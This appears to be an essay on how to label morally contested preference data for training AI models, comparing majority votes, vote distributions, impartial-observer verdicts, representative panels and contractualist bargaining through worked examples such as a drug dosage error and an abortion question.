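Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why this matters more for values than for facts. If we knew a moral rule was correct, we could justify imposing it by showing that it was. But reasonable people disagree about moral questions, and even about whether those questions have correct answers, so we can't justify a rule this way. Democratic approaches try to justify it politically instead, by giving the people affected a say. An observer's verdict on a moral question can't provide that justification, because it is one more contestable claim about what is right.

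The same uncertainty also weakens one argument for voting, because Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could use the theorem to defend voting among themselves. The democratic case therefore has to rest mainly on fairness. Steingrüber and Baum think that case has gaps too, and they lean towards combining expert judgement with public participation.

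MINT Research's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that RLHF and constitutional AI provide neither good evidence nor political legitimacy for morally controversial outputs. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are only techniques for putting norms into a model, and that either experts or the public could choose the norms. This seems right, and it also applies to the observer target, where the legitimacy of a label of 0.9 depends on who produced it and how.

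An impartial observer's verdict is easy to misrepresent. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises independent annotators but keeps control of the result. A company that picks the panel, words the question and chooses which verdicts to use could say that an impartial observer made the decision. If the model then harmed someone, part of the blame would seem to fall on this imaginary observer.

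### How a minority disappears

Suppose four in ten annotators object to an answer on moral grounds, and a panel concludes that an impartial observer would assign it 0.9. Once that number replaces the votes, the training data for this comparison looks as if nine in ten people had approved. Neither the preference model nor anyone who later inspects the data can learn that the objection was common.

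*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) describes how language models could produce this effect on a large scale. Neuman asks whether they might offer a "view from everywhere", since they learn from people in many social positions without occupying any of them. But he warns of "alignment-induced consensus", in which post-training rewards models for acknowledging every perspective, avoiding offence and recommending compromise. The single moderate answer that results can sound calm and wise while hiding that people's judgements form several clusters with incompatible values.

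Neuman adds that similar prose could come from real impartial reasoning, from averaging the training text, or from repeating the norms of educated, English-speaking institutions. To separate these, he proposes giving models dilemmas about invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, and checking whether the verdict changes when familiar names replace the invented ones. This would detect favouritism towards particular groups but not a habit of compromising, because a model that always compromises would give the same verdict with either set of names.

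Human panels can have the same problem. SHELF assumes that the observer would see merit in every expert's opinion. That is sensible for a disease rate, where the truth may well lie between the estimates. On a moral question, the assumption favours a middle position before anyone has made an argument, and both camps may reject that position.

### Reasons, dissent, appeals and representative panels

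Requiring the panel to publish its reasons and record any dissent, as a defender of the observer target could suggest, can fail. The US Supreme Court case *Scott v. Harris* is an example. In 2001, police near Atlanta chased Victor Harris, who was speeding and refused to stop. An officer rammed his car, and the crash left him quadriplegic. Eight justices ruled against Harris in 2007, writing that a video of the chase so discredited his account that no reasonable jury could have believed it. The ninth, Justice Stevens, watched the same video and believed Harris's account. The majority posted the video online for the public to judge instead of trying to rebut Stevens.

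Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video of the chase to about 1,350 Americans. A fairly large majority saw it as the Court did, but African Americans, people on low incomes, residents of the Northeast, liberals and Democrats tended to be more sympathetic to Harris. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman argue that the Court may have reached a defensible result for a bad reason, because calling a view unreasonable tells everyone who holds it that the law has no place for them. They would have preferred a different reason, such as the need to avoid inconsistent verdicts from different juries.

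The dissent was on record and the evidence was public, but publishing them did not resolve the objections of people who disagreed. Kahan and colleagues surveyed how people saw the chase. They argue that the Court's legitimacy was damaged, but they did not measure that damage. Their advice still applies to labels. A panel can give others a premise to dispute by writing "we gave safety priority over the user's wish for a direct answer", instead of only insulting them by writing "no impartial person could prefer A".

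Dissent also has to be recorded in a form that an auditor can use. If the developer stores the original votes next to each observer label, the auditor can check whose votes the observer overrules. An observer is probably not impartial if they side against one group of annotators far more often than against others and the published explanations don't justify the difference.

Appeals would give people outside the panel a way to object. Neuman thinks the people affected must be able to correct a model's account of their views and contest how much weight it gives them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and warns that replacing annotators with model judges may remove ways for people to contest the values that go into AI systems.

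But appeals are hard to organise for training data. Users see a model's answers but not the labels behind them, and reversing one label among many thousands would hardly change the model. An appeal would have to challenge a published rule or a whole class of answers, and the developer would have to relabel the data and train again. Someone other than the developer would also have to hear the appeal, or the final decision would return to the designers.

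A representative panel answers the objection more directly. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested one version in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They drew a panel of 145 by lottery from the 1,394 people who rated answers for PRISM, so that it roughly matched US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. They then trained one Llama model on the panel's comparisons and another on everyone's. GPT-5.2 judged both models' answers against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The panel's model beat the other 61.8% of the time.

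A third model complicates what looks like strong support for representative panels. Sana and colleagues trained it on everyone's comparisons and weighted each person by their chance of being on the panel. They prove that its training objective equals the objective for training on a panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. Yet it beat the unweighted model only 52.0% of the time. Representativeness may therefore explain only a small part of the panel's success. The rest could come from the particular 145 people drawn, or from training repeatedly on a tenth as many comparisons, although the ranking stayed the same when the researchers shortened the training. Only 56 of the 145 took part from the United States.

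Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values and do not fully capture democratic legitimacy. A panel must also express real opinions, because even a perfectly representative one represents nobody's views if its members click at random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri and colleagues, argues that developers should establish whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

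### What could the parties agree to?

Contractualists ask what the people concerned could agree to, rather than what an impartial judge would think. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, not to identify the true ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) predicts that people will agree on norms far more easily than on how to rank every possible outcome.

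Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, make the idea more exact. People join an agreement freely when each expects to do better with it than without it. One way to choose among possible agreements is to multiply everyone's gains and pick the agreement with the largest product:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Here Δuⱼ is person j's gain over having no agreement. Suppose two camps are negotiating over how an assistant should answer questions about abortion law. Policy X would give camp 1 a gain of 10 and camp 2 a gain of 1, while policy Y would give each a gain of 4. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who maximises average utility, picks X (5.5 against 4). The product of the gains is higher for Y (16 against 10), because a large gain for one camp doesn't easily make up for a tiny gain for the other.

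The product also doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. If we triple camp 2's scale, the averages become 6.5 for X and 8 for Y, so the observer switches from X to Y. The products become 30 and 48, so Y still wins.

But the result depends on what happens without an agreement. If camp 1 would get 3 units anyway, perhaps because the developer's default already suits it, it gains only 7 from X and 1 from Y. The products are then 7 and 4, so X wins. Camp 1 gets a better deal because it has less to lose if there is no agreement, which few people would call impartial. Contractualists therefore have to say which starting point is fair.

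They also have to say how anyone would know what the parties would accept. Real negotiations are slow, so Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems simulate them when a simple rule isn't good enough. They tested this on 240 cases. In one, an AI agent has to decide whether to open a colleague's protected file when it can't reach the colleague to ask. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right, while models told to apply rules did poorly on those cases. However, the researchers had decided the right answers themselves by contractualist reasoning, so the experiment shows that models can follow the method but doesn't show that real people would accept the outcome.

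Robinson argues that a philosopher can always produce hypothetical agreement by imagining away whatever divides people, but others can then reject the imagined conditions. For example, someone might claim that people who didn't know who they would be in a crash would choose self-driving cars that minimise total harm. Others could doubt this, or ask why that choice matters if most actual people want cars that protect their passengers. Hypothetical contracts have much the same weakness as ideal observers, who may also disagree with one another.

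The two approaches can be combined. Levine and colleagues mention that imagining an impartial spectator might be a shortcut to working out what the parties would agree to. On that reading, the observer's verdict is a prediction of what real people would agree to, and a developer can test it by asking members of each camp whether they accept it.

### Four disagreements and what each target teaches

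Robinson argues that the right way to resolve a disagreement depends on what kind it is. When people disagree about facts, they should use whatever method best finds the truth. If Carla wants a skiing holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no truth to find, so they need a fair compromise. Moral disagreements are harder, because people can reasonably try to find the truth, seek a fair compromise, or apply a moral principle directly.

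This fits three of the four causes of disagreement found among annotators, and missing context adds another. The table gives one example of each, with ten annotators and invented votes. The numbers are labels for answer A:

| Cause | The two answers | Majority | Distribution | Observer | Best supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A is friendly but doubles the safe dose of a drug; B is dry and correct | 1 | 0.7 | 0.03 | Observer |
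| Missing context | Asked for a day trip from Cambridge, A suggests Ely in England and B suggests Salem in Massachusetts | 1 | 0.6 | 0.32 | A separate label for each context |
| Taste | A has an excited tone and B a neutral one | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Distribution, unless the designers have chosen a style |
| Contested moral question | A girl asks about abortion; A advises against it and B in favour | 1 | 0.6 | Depends on who speaks for the observer | Distribution as a record, with a representative decision about what to do |

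The dosage case is like the wrong-date case. Both vote-based labels favor an answer containing a dangerous mistake because the answer is friendly, while an observer can check the dose and rank B far ahead. Coyne also gives medication dosage as an example of a question on which annotators should serve as evidence.

In the Cambridge case, six annotators live in England and four in the United States, and each assumes that the user means the nearer city. Majority labels would train the model to answer for England every time. The 60% share isn't much better, because it reflects where the annotators live. An observer might know that only 30% of the users who ask this are in England. If 95% of those users and 5% of the others would prefer A, the right label is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32.

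That is a better estimate for an unknown user, but many people would still get a day trip for the wrong Cambridge. If the system can see the user's location, the developer should add it to the prompt and use two labels, 0.95 for users in England and 0.05 for users in Massachusetts. Otherwise, a third answer that asks which Cambridge the user means would probably be better than either.

As with length, the observer has no reason to change the 0.6 for tone. But Coyne thinks companies are entitled to decide the tone of their own products, and a company that has chosen a neutral tone doesn't need annotators' votes or an observer's verdict.

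*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the study behind the abortion question, in which people considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion. Training on the majority label would teach one camp's advice as if it were correct. Training on the distribution would at least preserve the division, but the language model would still have to answer her. An observer could check any medical or legal claims in the two answers, and that part of the verdict deserves as much weight as in the dosage case. But the observer has no recognised standard for judging the advice itself.

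Edelman and colleagues point out that preferences recorded without people's reasons make such a dispute look like a difference in taste. The study they describe therefore asked participants what they would pay attention to in replying to her, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. People who would vote for opposite advice may agree on much of this, and a developer could use what they agree on to write a third answer that helps her think without deciding for her. This won't always be enough, since two people can care about compassion and still disagree about what it requires. A representative body is better suited to decide whether the assistant should ever give a recommendation on abortion, since people can accept its decision without agreeing with it.

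### When one comparison raises several questions

Real comparisons often mix these causes. Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, such as accuracy, tone and offensiveness, and choosing annotators, questions and a method of combining answers to suit each one. Even "helpfulness" covers several things, including correctness and length.

In the dosage case, suppose the developer asks about accuracy and tone separately. On accuracy, the observer's label for A is 0.03, which gives a score gap of −3.476. On tone, seven of the ten annotators prefer A, which gives a gap of 0.847. If the two scores count equally, the gaps add up to −2.629 and the model gives A a 7% chance of being better. The annotators' preference for a friendly manner still counts, but it no longer hides the mistake.

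The developer still has to choose the weights. Tone would need to count about 4.1 times as much as accuracy for A to win, so almost any sensible choice gives the same winner here. In closer cases the weights decide the result. Coyne admits that the proposal doesn't settle them and suggests asking again whether designers should choose, annotators should give evidence, or representatives should decide.

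Splitting also helps with Coyne's example of whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne assigns this to representatives, even though the question has a factual answer, because refusing raises issues of democratic legitimacy. It seems better to treat it as two questions. A representative panel could reasonably decide that an assistant should stay out of some political arguments. But if the assistant does answer, it should say that Joe Biden won, whatever the panel votes.

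Somebody must also decide which questions are factual, which gives a developer another way to misuse the observer: labelling a moral dispute as factual takes it away from the annotators. In *Scott v. Harris*, people who had watched the same video of a car chase disagreed along cultural and political lines about how dangerous it was, even though this seemed to be a question of fact. When such a split persists after everyone has seen the evidence, values may be involved, but whole groups can also share a factual mistake.

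Robinson argues that the choice of how to handle moral disagreement is best framed in terms of moral risk. A developer who is unsure whether a comparison involves an error or a legitimate difference of view could similarly ask which mistake would do more harm. Accepting an error as a legitimate view could leave a dangerous dose in the answer, while dismissing a legitimate view could teach a widely used model that millions of people's moral convictions are wrong.
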